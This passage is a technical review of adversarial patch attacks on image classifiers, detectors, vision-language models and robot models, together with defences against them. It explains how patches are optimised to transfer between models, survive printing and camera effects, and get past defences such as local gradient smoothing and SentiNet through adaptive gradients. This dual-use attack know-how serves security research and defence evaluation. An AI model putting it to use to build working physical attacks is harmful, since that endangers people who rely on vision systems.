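Fendley and colleagues had asked a similar question in 2020 and reached what looks like the opposite answer. They used gradients to find the salient parts of each photograph, meaning those that most affected the score of its correct class. They expected a patch to work best there, and compared salient, random and non-salient positions. They wrote that the gain from salient positions was slight and not statistically significant, so an attacker might as well place the patch at random.

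Their own table is less dismissive. For patches optimised at random positions, moving to a salient position raised targeted success by these amounts:

| Target classes | Random position | Salient position | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 easiest | 94.8% | 96.0% | 1.2 points |
| Middle 15 | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.6 points |
| 15 hardest | 34.9% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Attacks on the easiest target classes had almost no room to improve. Among the hardest, success varied so much from class to class that the gain of 7.8 points could be chance. The gain in the middle group looks real, because success varied less between classes and the gain was more than three times its standard error, by a rough calculation from the published spreads.

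The two studies found similar gains but described them differently. PatchMap found gains of 3 to 7 points from aiming at the object and presented this as an important weakness. Fendley and colleagues found gains of 1 to 8 points from aiming at salient regions and advised that this was not worth the effort.

The studies also differ in design. Fendley and colleagues made their patches on the network they attacked and counted a success only when the network predicted the target class. Patches that strong can often succeed from any position. PatchMap used patches made on other networks and counted any wrong answer, so a patch could succeed just by hiding the object. Position should therefore matter more in PatchMap, and it is a little surprising that the difference is so small.

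Position did make a large difference in one part of the 2020 study. Patches optimised at random positions did badly in non-salient places, and optimising them for those places helped a lot. Success there rose from 44.5% to 76.6% for the target "oil platform", and from 4.7% to 14.1% for "alp", the hardest target. An attacker who knows that her patch will sit in the background should therefore train it there. This helps explain how LaVAN can work in a corner, even though its patches reached high confidence far more often when Karmon and colleagues swept them across the whole picture.

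### Vision transformers

A low transfer rate shows that the source networks differ from the model under attack, but it is poor evidence that the model is robust. In Kumar and Agarwal's table, vision transformers lost only about 2 points of accuracy, and the patches produced the target label in fewer than 1% of pictures, but those patches had been made for other networks. When Gu and colleagues optimised a single square directly on a small transformer, they fooled it about twice as often as they fooled ResNet-50.

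In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four transformers to tell pictures with a person from pictures without one, and optimised a patch on each. The transformers missed between 40.0% and 99.97% of the people. Because each transformer had its own patch, these results show that the method transfers from convolutional networks to transformers, although Cools and colleagues describe the patches themselves as transferring. The closest they come to testing a finished patch on another model is one example picture, in which a patch made for one transformer cut another's confidence in "person" from 99.35% to 30.28%.

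Their patches were also much larger than those of AdvPatch and LaVAN, starting at about 30% of the picture. A patch that big can hide much of a person. The four transformers share the same basic design, so the differences between them are still interesting. Two differed mainly in the photographs they were trained on before fine-tuning. The one trained on the larger collection missed 40.0% of people, and the other missed 66.4%. Cools and colleagues credit the larger collection, which is plausible, but a single patch per model is weak evidence.

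An attacker who doesn't know what kind of network she faces can train on both kinds. Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, did this for street scenes, using networks that label every pixel as road, car, pole and so on. Their score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, with 1 being perfect. An earlier patch, made on one convolutional network called PIDNet-S, served as the baseline:

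| Network | No patch | Random patch | Patch made on PIDNet-S | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.730 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.739 |
| PIDNet-L | 0.904 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.753 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.641 |

The baseline patch harmed the network used to make it, but it did no more harm than random pixels to PIDNet-M and PIDNet-L, which are larger versions of the same design. Dutta and Zhang found that transfer of their image-specific patches depended on how similar the two networks were and on their relative sizes. For the baseline patch, a difference in size within one family seems to have been enough to prevent transfer.

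Aggarwal and colleagues trained OmniPatch first on a transformer, then on that transformer and PIDNet-S together. The two networks' gradients often favor opposite changes to the same pixels, so they added a term that rewards changes on which the gradients agree. The patch covers 1.9% of the picture and lowered the score on networks not used in training by 0.07 to 0.15. They also placed it near the kind of object the transformer was least sure about, so the comparison with the baseline doesn't isolate the benefit of training on two kinds of network. The results are encouraging for someone attacking an unknown classifier, but they are untargeted and come from a different task, so they can't replace a test of AdvPatch itself.

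### Vision-language models and robots

Some universal patches transfer between vision-language models, which take in a picture and text and reply in words. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a universal patch made on one model that also performed strongly on three others. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), Hu, Dong and colleagues made a universal patch for infrared pictures that disrupted labels, captions and answers to questions. They describe its transfer between models more cautiously, as "measurable".

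The attack by Hu and colleagues is too different from AdvPatch to compare directly. They restricted their patch to a few smooth curves so that it would show up in an infrared camera, and searched for it without gradients. The curves allow far fewer patterns than an AdvPatch, whose pixels can be set freely. Vision-language models also often share the same image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, so apparent transfer between two models can sometimes be a second attack on the same component.

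Tests on robots give clearer evidence of how much a patch can lose in transfer, because Huang and colleagues compared versions of the same model. They optimised patches on a version of the robot model MolmoAct that had extra training on one set of robot data, then tried them on the version without it. The robot carried out the attacker's task in 48% of trials on the first version and 18% on the second. With another model, InstructVLA, success fell from 33% to 9% when they moved the patches from a version that ignores the robot's own joint positions to one that uses them. Huang and colleagues consider even the lower rates worrying, since many companies start from the same public models and adapt them privately. That is fair, as an attacker can try more than once. But since over half the effect disappeared between versions of the same model, a success rate on one model is weak evidence of how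 well a patch will work on an unrelated one.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* suggests that earlier robot patches transferred badly because some had come to look like the robot's gripper in the training pictures and others had taken on shapes that suited only the source model. Its own patch disturbs image features that different models share, rather than targeting one model's final output, and it transferred better across models and tasks. By this reasoning, AdvPatch's toaster-like appearance may help it transfer, because any ImageNet classifier has to recognise toasters, but the ImageNet-Patch results show that this advantage is limited.

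### One patch for every picture

It is difficult to make a patch work on unfamiliar pictures as well as on unfamiliar models. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* found universal attacks much harder than single-image ones. The success of its method, HardPatch, also depends heavily on where the patch is placed.

HardPatch divides a picture into 49 tiles, blanks out each one in turn, and measures how much the model's output changes. It then adds noise to the most sensitive tile and adjusts the noise by trial and error. If that doesn't fool the model, it moves on to the next most sensitive tile, up to a limit of four.

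The attack works better when it adds noise to the most sensitive tiles first. The attacker wants the model to reply with a chosen text, and the score is how similar the reply is to that text. For BLIP-2, one of the models tested, the score on a classification task was 0.41 with no attack, 0.71 with tiles in random order and 0.86 with the most sensitive tiles first. Choosing tiles by sensitivity therefore accounted for about a third of the attack's total effect.

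A universal attack loses some of that advantage because it must use tiles that are sensitive on average. It took more queries and ended with lower scores. PatchMap's gap between random and best positions has the same cause, since the best position also varies by photograph.

The comparison probably understates the problem. The tiles for the universal attack came from averages over the whole test set, so the attack was scored on the same pictures used to build it, while AdvPatch and LaVAN's universal patches had to work on new ones. On the other hand, HardPatch allows only faint noise, at most 16/255 per pixel value. AdvPatch can replace its pixels entirely, and can add strong evidence for a class in a part of the picture that the model wasn't otherwise using.

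## Do printed patches work in front of a camera?

Most of the success rates so far come from patches pasted into image files. Brown and colleagues also printed their ensemble patch on a standard colour printer and placed it in a variety of real scenes. In their published example, VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added the printed patch to the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

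The test of the printed AdvPatch was white-box, because the classifier it attacked, VGG16, was one of the five networks used to make the patch. The AdvPatch paper came with a video but gave no physical success rate, so the demonstration shows that a printed AdvPatch can work, but not how often.

They also tried the sticker on Demitasse, another developer's image-recognition app for phones. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture, more than in the banana photograph. They suggested that the patch did worse here because they hadn't optimised it for printing. But they had no access to the app's model, which alone could explain much of the weakness. Even without printing, the ImageNet-Patch patches rarely produced their target label on networks not used to make them. Giving the app an image file with the patch pasted in would have shown how much of the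 weakness came from printing.

The paper includes a copy of the sticker for readers to print, with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. That is close to the 22.5-degree limit in the released training code.

### LaVAN on paper

Karmon and colleagues wrote that they did not attempt a physical attack. Nobody can print their network-domain patches. An attacker could print their image-domain patches, but these have little margin for any weakening by the printer or camera. In the corner tests, the image-domain patches made the target the top answer 74.1% of the time, but with at least 90% confidence only 28.3% of the time.

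LaVAN's training also prepares patches poorly for printing, since it never varied their size or angle. Sharma and colleagues say in their survey that LaVAN lacks robustness to rotation and changes of location. The criticism about rotation fits the training method, but the one about location applies only to the image-specific patches, since the universal ones worked in most parts of the picture.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a printed LaVAN patch. In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues (2022) printed their own patches but tested LaVAN only in image files.

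### What the printer and the camera change

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that, on average, 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patches and their printed versions. That figure doesn't measure how large the differences were, but the printed patches were also less effective. Patches pasted into image files lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66. Printed patches lowered it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the digital drop.

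AdvPatch's random shifts, scaling and rotation prepare a patch for some of these changes but not others:

| Change | Do random shifts, scaling and rotation cover it? | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the picture | Yes | None needed |
| Size, which depends on distance | Yes, within the trained range | A wider range |
| Rotation of an upright sticker | Yes, within the trained range | A wider range |
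| Perspective, when the camera is off to one side | No | Simulated 3D viewpoints |
| Ink colours | No | Printability penalty or colour correction |
| Lighting | No | Random brightness and contrast |
| Blur and lost detail | Partly, since shrinking a patch also mixes its pixels | Smoothness penalty, random blur |
| Camera processing | No | Random noise, compression and colour changes |

A printability penalty makes the optimisation avoid colours that the printer can't produce. Sharif and colleagues introduced it for their eyeglass frames. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) gives a simple version, which amounts to

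`printability penalty = average over pixels of |p - c|`

Here p is the colour of a patch pixel and c is a colour from a list of printable colours, usually the one nearest to p. If the printer's strongest green comes out as 0.8, a pixel with a green value of 1.0 adds 0.2 to the sum. The attacker adds this penalty to the loss, so the optimisation uses an unprintable colour only where it helps the attack enough to outweigh the penalty.

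Huang and colleagues, who attacked robots, accounted for how printing and photographing a patch change its colours. They printed a board of known colours, photographed it, and trained a small neural network to predict how each colour would look in the photograph. During optimisation, they passed every patch through this network before pasting it into the scene. The correction covers the camera and the room's lighting as well as the ink, but it may not suit a different printer or room.

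Limiting a patch's colours to those a printer can produce may not weaken it much. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of attacks on detectors for overhead aerial images, patches limited to measured ink colours worked as well as patches with the same number of much more vivid colours.

Printing errors also matter less for patches than for faint attacks on whole images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which describes tests with 113 printouts, calls printing distortion the major obstacle to such attacks. Its method calculates the loss from the classifier's outputs for photographs of the printouts, because its outputs for the original files poorly predict those results. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so an ink error of 20 could cancel a change. A patch that turns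 a black pixel white changes it by 255, and the same error would remove only 8% of that.

Distance makes the patch smaller and mixes its colours. Doubling the distance halves the patch's width in the picture, so a sticker that covered 10% of the area now covers 2.5%. If one camera pixel then takes in a black patch pixel and the white one beside it, the camera records grey. A smoothness penalty discourages patterns that depend on such fine detail:

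`smoothness penalty = average over pixels of sqrt((right - p)^2 + (below - p)^2)`

"Right" and "below" are the values of the neighbouring pixels. In a chessboard pattern of one-pixel squares, every pixel away from the edges adds √2, or about 1.41. In a patch 50 pixels wide with a black left half and a white right half, only one pixel in each row adds anything, and the average is 0.02.

The camera also distorts the printed pattern. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) lists the lens and the sensor's processor among the causes of distortion. Two phones can therefore record the same sticker differently. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites research in which differences between cameras strongly affected whether an attack kept working.

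### Looking at the sticker from the side

In *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) measured how viewpoint affects AdvPatch-style patches. They calculated how a flat patch would look to a camera from different angles and distances and pasted the result into ImageNet photographs, without printing any patches. The attack on ResNet-50 was targeted and white-box. They used earlier tests to choose 15 target classes (five easy, five medium and five hard) and tested every patch on 320 images at each viewpoint.

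The table gives the targeted success rate averaged over the whole tested range, including viewpoints not used to train the patch. The distance units are arbitrary.

| What varied in the test | Range used in training | 5 easy targets | 5 middling targets | 5 hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways angle | None | 34% | 26% | 6% |
| Sideways angle | Up to 60° either way | 52% | 47% | 7% |
| Rotation, like a steering wheel | None | 8% | 6% | 1% |
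| Rotation, like a steering wheel | Any angle | 81% | 49% | 2% |
| Distance | Fixed at 7 | 31% | 22% | 4% |
| Distance | 4 to 10 | 67% | 57% | 20% |

Training on more viewpoints helped in nearly every case, but success still dropped sharply at about 60 degrees to the side and was zero in almost every case by 70. A flat sticker's apparent width shrinks with the cosine of the angle, to about half at 60 degrees and a third at 70, so the patch covers less of the picture and its detail is squeezed together. The test covered 180 degrees, so a patch that always worked up to 60 degrees to either side and never beyond would average 67%, which makes 52% a fairly good result.

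Rotation has no such limit, because a rotated sticker keeps its full size. When trained without rotation, patches for the easy and medium-difficulty targets came close to 100% upright but failed as soon as they were tilted. Training on every angle made them work at every angle, though with a lower peak. The 20-degree limit on the toaster sticker therefore comes from how Brown and colleagues trained it, and an attacker could widen it.

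Lennon and colleagues didn't simulate changes in lighting or colour, and they gave the attacker full access to the model. Their success rates are probably higher than the same patches would achieve when printed. The cutoff at steep angles, however, follows from geometry and should apply to any flat sticker.

### Trials with printed patches

Doan and colleagues reported the highest success rate among the printed trials of universal patches, with more than 90% of frames classified as the class the attacker chose. They used an image generator to search for patches that look like flowers, and also made less natural-looking ones. They printed the patches at 300 dots per inch, without any correction for the printer, and filmed them indoors and outdoors with an iPhone 6S. In one attack, a face-recognition network identified a person with a flower patch as Barack Obama.

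Neither the paper nor the demonstration page by Doan and colleagues gives the number of frames. Consecutive video frames are also nearly identical. At 30 frames a second, a ten-second clip contains 300 frames but may show only one room, one object and a narrow range of viewpoints. A patch that succeeds in 90% of frames could therefore still fail in many other rooms. The result does show that a large patch made without a printability penalty can still work after ordinary printing.

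Dutta and Zhang ran a smaller trial of IAP, the attack that produces nearly invisible patches in image files. They started the printed patch from a picture of a sticker and optimised it over four positions. They tested it on five kinds of object, with five photographs of each from varying viewpoints, and reported an average untargeted success rate of 70%. With only 25 photographs, that figure could be off by about 18 percentage points either way by chance. Their digital tests succeeded on about 99% of images, but those attacks were targeted, so we can't tell from the two rates how much printing weakened the attack.

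A different attack with the same initials, from *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021), used a printability penalty. The researchers stuck the patches on five real street signs. The classifier was right on 67 photographs of the clean signs but only 34 of the patched ones. The clean and patched signs were photographed on different days at the same time of day, which controls for the sun's position but not the weather.

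*The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a success rate of close to 80% for printed patches against the traffic-sign classifier used to make them. The rate was similar across viewing angles but fell with distance. The researchers printed the signs on A4 paper, which is much smaller than real signs, so the distances at which the attack weakened don't apply directly to signs on a road.

These trials are hard to compare because they count success differently. *CAAP* (2026), a study of palmprint recognition, took 20 photographs of each person and counted a targeted attack as successful if at least one of them worked. If each photograph had an independent 10% chance of success, that rule would give a success rate of 88%. The rule may suit a door lock that allows 20 attempts, but the resulting rate can't be compared with a success rate per photograph.

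Some recent trials are too small to give a useful success rate. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) tests a printed patch, meant to stop a detector from recognising a bottle, under four conditions. Two used the original bottle, which the detector labelled "chair" in one and "tvmonitor" in the other. In the other two, which used new bottles, the detector still gave the label "bottle" but drew the box in the wrong place, once with 0.81 confidence. The paper counts all four as failures of the detector, but the patch changed the label only on the original bottle.

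### Evidence from road-sign detectors

The strongest reason for doubt comes from object detection. For *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) collected 14,651 road signs in real street photographs and worked out the perspective and lighting of each one, so that they could draw a patch onto it realistically. They didn't print the patches for the main test, but they chose their drawing method by comparing its results with 44 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a real sign with and without a printed patch.

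The program matches the patch to a sign's lighting by multiplying each patch value by one number and adding another. In a dim scene, these numbers might be 0.6 and 0.1. White (1) then becomes 0.7 and black (0) becomes 0.1, so the patch loses 40% of its contrast.

The comparison was a simple simulation, common in earlier research, that pasted a drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds. The table gives attack success rates on three detectors, with the simple simulation first and the realistic test second. An attack succeeded if the detector missed a sign it had found before or gave it the wrong label. The attacker had full access to the detector and made one patch for each of 11 types of sign.

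| Patch size | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% → 39.2% | 88.6% → 38.9% | 56.9% → 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3% → 56.1% | 91.1% → 52.8% | 72.6% → 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% → 82.0% | 100% → 86.1% | 96.4% → 83.5% |

The simple simulation overstated the patches' success in every case and did not reliably show which detector was weakest. With the smallest patch, it made YOLOF look much easier to fool than Faster R-CNN, but the two were equally easy to fool in the realistic test. Success rates for individual types of sign were also only weakly related between the two tests, so subtracting a constant would not correct the simple results.

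Lighting had a larger effect than perspective. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting step, the patches' success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Training the patches with random colour changes did not make them noticeably stronger in the realistic test, so this training may not be enough to deal with lighting.

These results don't show how far to lower AdvPatch's digital success rates to predict how it would do in front of a camera. Brown and colleagues pasted their patch into real photographs, while the simple simulation used a drawing of the object, which is another reason for its patches to fail on real signs. AdvPatch also attacks classifiers rather than detectors. Still, neither AdvPatch's digital test nor LaVAN's matched the patch to the scene's lighting, and REAP's results suggest that leaving this out makes such tests overstate how well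 patches work.

### Better ways to test a printed patch

A fair physical test has to keep everything except the patch the same, which is difficult with people, daylight and several sheets of paper. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) did this on a table, with a fixed camera, a single lamp and manual settings for focus, exposure and colour balance. It recorded 500 frames for each condition and included a plain white patch to show how much harm comes from covering part of the scene.

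Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, tested patches that hide people from detectors. They used life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, such as Taylor Swift and Danny DeVito, and displayed the patches on a screen in front of them. They could then switch patches without moving anything. They measured the detector's confidence at distances from 2 to 9 metres and at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side, and included a black screen and random pixels as controls. (The patch they call AdvPatch is a later one by other researchers, made to hide people, and not the toaster patch.)

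The controls were needed because the detector's confidence in the cut-outs fell with distance even without an adversarial patch. Without them, some of that drop would have looked like the patch's effect. The patches' own effect also tended to weaken with distance, but with large jumps between neighbouring positions, so a trial at only one or two distances could give an unusually strong or weak result. The protocol doesn't measure the losses from printing, because a screen emits its own light and has no ink.

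Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, tested classifiers with real prints. They attached targeted patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and photographed them from many viewpoints, with about 305 images per scene. The classifier was a vision transformer whose internals they had used to make the patches. They also built a 3D model of each scene from photographs, put the patch into the model and rendered it from the same viewpoints. As a third test, they pasted a geometrically transformed patch onto a flat picture of the scene, as most digital tests do. These are the targeted success rates:

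| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Flat overlay | 3D model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
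| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All photographs | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Over all the photographs, the flat overlay overestimated the patches' success rate by only 6 percentage points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. At close range and angles beyond 45 degrees, it predicted success on 60% of photographs, but the printed patches almost never worked. Beyond 3 metres, it underestimated the success rate. The 3D model was much more accurate up to 3 metres, but overestimated the success rate by about 15 to 17 points beyond that.

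Between 1 and 3 metres, the patches succeeded more often at angles beyond 45 degrees than head-on. But with only seven scenes, the groups may contain different objects, or different angles within the same range, so the table can't isolate the effect of angle. Yuan and Zhang also made each patch for a particular object from a single starting view, unlike AdvPatch, so the 45.3% figure doesn't estimate how well a universal sticker would work.

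The AdvScene tests then used 3D models of 59 other scenes to compare ways of making targeted patches. Patches trained without random transformations rarely worked except near their starting view. Random changes of geometry helped most, while random blur or camera effects alone hardly helped. The tests varied the viewpoint but kept the lighting fixed, so they don't contradict REAP's finding about lighting.

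In the same comparison, the printability penalty made little difference at any of four strengths. But Yuan and Zhang used rendered scenes and printed nothing, so they could measure only how much the penalty weakens the attack. Finding out whether it helps would require printing patches trained with and without the penalty but otherwise in the same way.

The Demitasse test raised the question of how well a printed patch works on an unfamiliar model, and none of these protocols has settled it. Bagley and colleagues physically tested their patches on detectors they hadn't used in training, but wrote that the results were not good enough to report.

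## Which defences stop these patches?

Printing, distance and lighting can weaken a patch but don't reliably stop it, so researchers have tried to protect the classifier itself. The first defences against AdvPatch and LaVAN try to find the patch and remove it, or reject the image. They worked well against patches made without the defence in mind, but two of them failed once attackers took the defence into account. Certified defences, which came later, guarantee for some images that no patch up to a stated size will change the classifier's answer.

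### Finding the patch and painting over it

Naseer and colleagues started from the observation that neighbouring pixels in a patch tend to differ sharply, while most of a photograph changes gradually. Their defence, local gradient smoothing, suppresses regions full of sharp changes. ("Gradient" here means the change from one pixel to the next, not the classifier's gradient.) It works like this:

1. For each pixel, the program measures the change in value horizontally and vertically and combines the two into one number, g.
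2. It rescales g so that the sharpest change in the picture is 1 and the gentlest is 0.
3. It divides the picture into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets g to 0 in every block whose average is 0.1 or less, which leaves most of the photograph alone.
4. It multiplies each pixel by 1 − 2.3g, or by 0 if that number is negative.

Despite its name, the method darkens the patch more than it smooths it. A pixel with a value of 0.8 and a g of 0.3 becomes 0.8 × (1 − 0.69), or about 0.25. Any pixel with a g above 0.43 turns black.

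Digital watermarking, which Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, uses the classifier's gradient to calculate how strongly each pixel affects the loss. It then looks for a dense cluster of large values and fills in that region from its surroundings, much as an editor would remove a visible watermark from a photograph.

Naseer and colleagues compared the two on Inception v3, along with some general-purpose filters. The table gives the share of correct answers:

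| Defence | Clean photographs | LaVAN patch, 2% of picture | AdvPatch, 10% of picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.1% | 70.9% | 90.5% |
| Digital watermarking | 52.8% | 67.7% | 80% |
| Median filter | 70.6% | 63.9% | 49.1% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 45% |

The last column covers 1,000 selected pictures that the network had labelled "toaster" with at least 90% confidence, while the other columns cover all 50,000 validation photographs. The 90.5% is higher than the network's accuracy on clean photographs, so the selected pictures were probably easy to classify. We therefore can't tell from the two attack columns which patch is harder to stop.

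Watermarking did better on attacked photographs than on clean ones. A clean photograph has no patch to find, so the densest cluster of large gradients often lies on the object itself, and the defence paints over it. This lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 22.8 percentage points in this test. Hayes reported a loss of 12 points, on a different network and only 400 photographs.

### Trying the suspicious region on other pictures

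*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses the universality of these patches to detect them. A universal patch should fool the classifier in almost any picture, whereas a piece of an ordinary object usually shouldn't.

SentiNet first uses Grad-CAM to find the region that contributes most to the classifier's answer. It then makes heat maps for two other classes that seem to be in the picture, and subtracts the areas they share with that region. Next, it pastes what remains onto 100 clean pictures and counts how many get the same label as the original.

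A large but harmless region could also change the classifier's answers by hiding the objects in those pictures. SentiNet therefore repeats the pasting with random noise in place of the region's content. If the classifier stays confident with the noise but changes its answer with the real content, the content must be responsible. SentiNet then compares both measurements with those from clean images and rejects a picture that falls too far outside the usual range, so it needs no examples of attacks.

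An AdvPatch covering about 25% of the picture made VGG-16 classify 338 of 400 photographs as "toaster". SentiNet caught 333 of these (98.5%), but it also rejected 4.8% of clean photographs. Chou and colleagues then filmed a banana with and without a printed patch. The patch fooled the classifier in all 541 frames that included it. SentiNet caught 93.7% of these but raised a false alarm in nearly 10% of the 610 clean frames. Chou and colleagues suggest deciding by majority vote over several frames, which gave the right result for both videos.

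These results come from very large patches. In *Jujutsu*, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2021) tested SentiNet on ResNet-50 with patches covering 5% to 7% of the picture, and it caught 73.0% of them. SentiNet is also slow, adding an estimated 2.5 seconds per picture on Chou and colleagues' hardware, mostly to divide the picture into candidate regions.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

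An attacker who knows about a defence can account for it when computing the patch, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Some defences contain steps with no useful gradient, such as a cut-off that either keeps a block or discards it. Attackers commonly get around this by running the defence normally to get the classifier's answer, then calculating the gradient as if the defence had left the picture unchanged. The resulting gradient is approximate but often good enough to make the patch.

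Naseer and colleagues tried this shortcut on 1,000 photographs with LaVAN patches. The attack succeeded on 88% of the photographs with no defence, 25.6% with watermarking and 18% with local gradient smoothing. They concluded that local gradient smoothing, their own defence, resisted adaptive attacks better than the others did.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, overturned that conclusion. For local gradient smoothing, they dropped the pretence and calculated the gradient through the darkening step itself. For watermarking, they used the shortcut. The table gives the accuracy that remained on ImageNet with patches in the corners:

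| Defence | Attacker takes it into account? | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | No | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradient smoothing | Yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | No | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | Yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The shortcut probably failed against local gradient smoothing because it leaves the penalty for sharp edges out of the gradient. For example, an attacker following that gradient might make a white pixel whiter beside a black one. This sharpens the edge, so the defence darkens the pixel more and weakens the attack. The full gradient includes the darkening, so following it moves the patch towards patterns that change gradually enough to survive.

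Chiang and colleagues could compute a new patch for every picture, and they counted any wrong answer as a success. Their results show that neither defence is reliable, but a universal patch might not get past them as easily, because the same patch would have to survive the defence and work on every background.

It is less clear whether SentiNet stops these patches. Chou and colleagues trained patches to produce smaller heat maps and found that the patches fooled the classifier less often as the heat shrank. They took this as a sign that an attacker can't both fool the classifier and keep the patch off the heat map. But Subramanya and colleagues trained a "bus" patch that worked without attracting any Grad-CAM heat. SentiNet uses that heat to choose which regions to test, so it can't test a patch that attracts none.

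### The first proof

Each broken defence had looked strong against the attacks its inventors tried, so Chiang and colleagues proposed one whose guarantee doesn't depend on any particular attack. Their method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range of possible values for each unit in the network. A pixel under the patch could have any value from 0 to 1, while every other pixel keeps its known value. If a unit in the first layer computes 2a − b, where a is an uncovered pixel of 0.5 and b is under the patch, its output must lie between 0 and 1. The method passes these ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible score for the true class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no patch in that position can change the classification.

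The program has to repeat this for every position, and even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has hundreds. The ranges also tend to be wider than the values a real patch could produce, so the network needs special training to keep them narrow. On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of that size in ten classes, the method classified 47.8% of clean pictures correctly and could certify 30.8% against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. It required too much computation to run on ImageNet.

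### PatchGuard

PatchGuard, the defence by Xiang and colleagues that came up in the discussion of local logits, does scale to ImageNet. It uses a network with small receptive fields, so a patch can corrupt only a small window of cells in the final grid. For each class, PatchGuard:

1. sets negative local logits to zero;
2. slides a window over the grid, large enough to hold every cell that a patch could corrupt, and finds the position with the highest total for that class;
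3. removes the cells in that window and adds up the rest.

The class with the highest remaining total is the answer.

Suppose a patch can corrupt only one cell in a row of eight. Each cell gives the true class a score of 3 and a wrong class a score of 1, so the totals are 24 and 8. If the attacker raises the wrong class's score to 100 in one cell, PatchGuard removes that cell from the wrong class's total, which leaves 7. If the attacker chooses a value below 1 to avoid removal, PatchGuard removes an ordinary cell instead, and the total is still below 7. The attacker can also lower the true class's score to 0 in the corrupted cell. PatchGuard then removes another cell, worth 3, from the true class's total, which leaves 18, still more than the wrong class's total.

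The same argument works for any grid. PatchGuard removes the window with the highest total, so it removes at least as much as the attacker added. The wrong class therefore cannot keep more than it had outside the corrupted window. For every window and every wrong class, the program compares that limit with the lowest total the true class could have. If the true class's total is always higher, the image is certified.

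The small receptive fields reduce accuracy because each cell's output depends on a piece of the picture only 17 pixels wide. Before PatchGuard is added, the network classifies 56.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. PatchGuard's masking lowers the network's accuracy only slightly, to between 54.1% and 55.1%.

### PatchCleanser: two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids that loss by masking the picture rather than the network's internal features, so the defence works with any classifier. If a mask covers the whole patch, the classifier receives an ordinary photograph with a blank square in it and will usually label it correctly, but it is difficult to know which mask covered the patch.

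The masks must overlap enough that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. Consider a "picture" that is a single row of six pixels, with a patch two pixels wide. Three masks are enough:

```
pixel    1 2 3 4 5 6
mask A   X X X . . .
mask B   . . X X X .
mask C   . . . X X X
```

A patch on pixels 1–2 or 2–3 is under A, one on 3–4 is under B, one on 4–5 is under both B and C, and one on 5–6 is under C.

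Suppose the picture shows a dog, and the attacker puts a "toaster" patch on pixels 5 and 6. In the first round, PatchCleanser applies each mask separately. Masks A and B leave some of the patch visible, so the classifier outputs "toaster". With mask C, which covers the whole patch, it outputs "dog". "Toaster" has the majority, but PatchCleanser checks every minority label before accepting the majority label. It keeps C in place and adds each of the three masks in turn. The classifier outputs "dog" every time because C already covers the patch. Since the second round is unanimous, PatchCleanser returns "dog".

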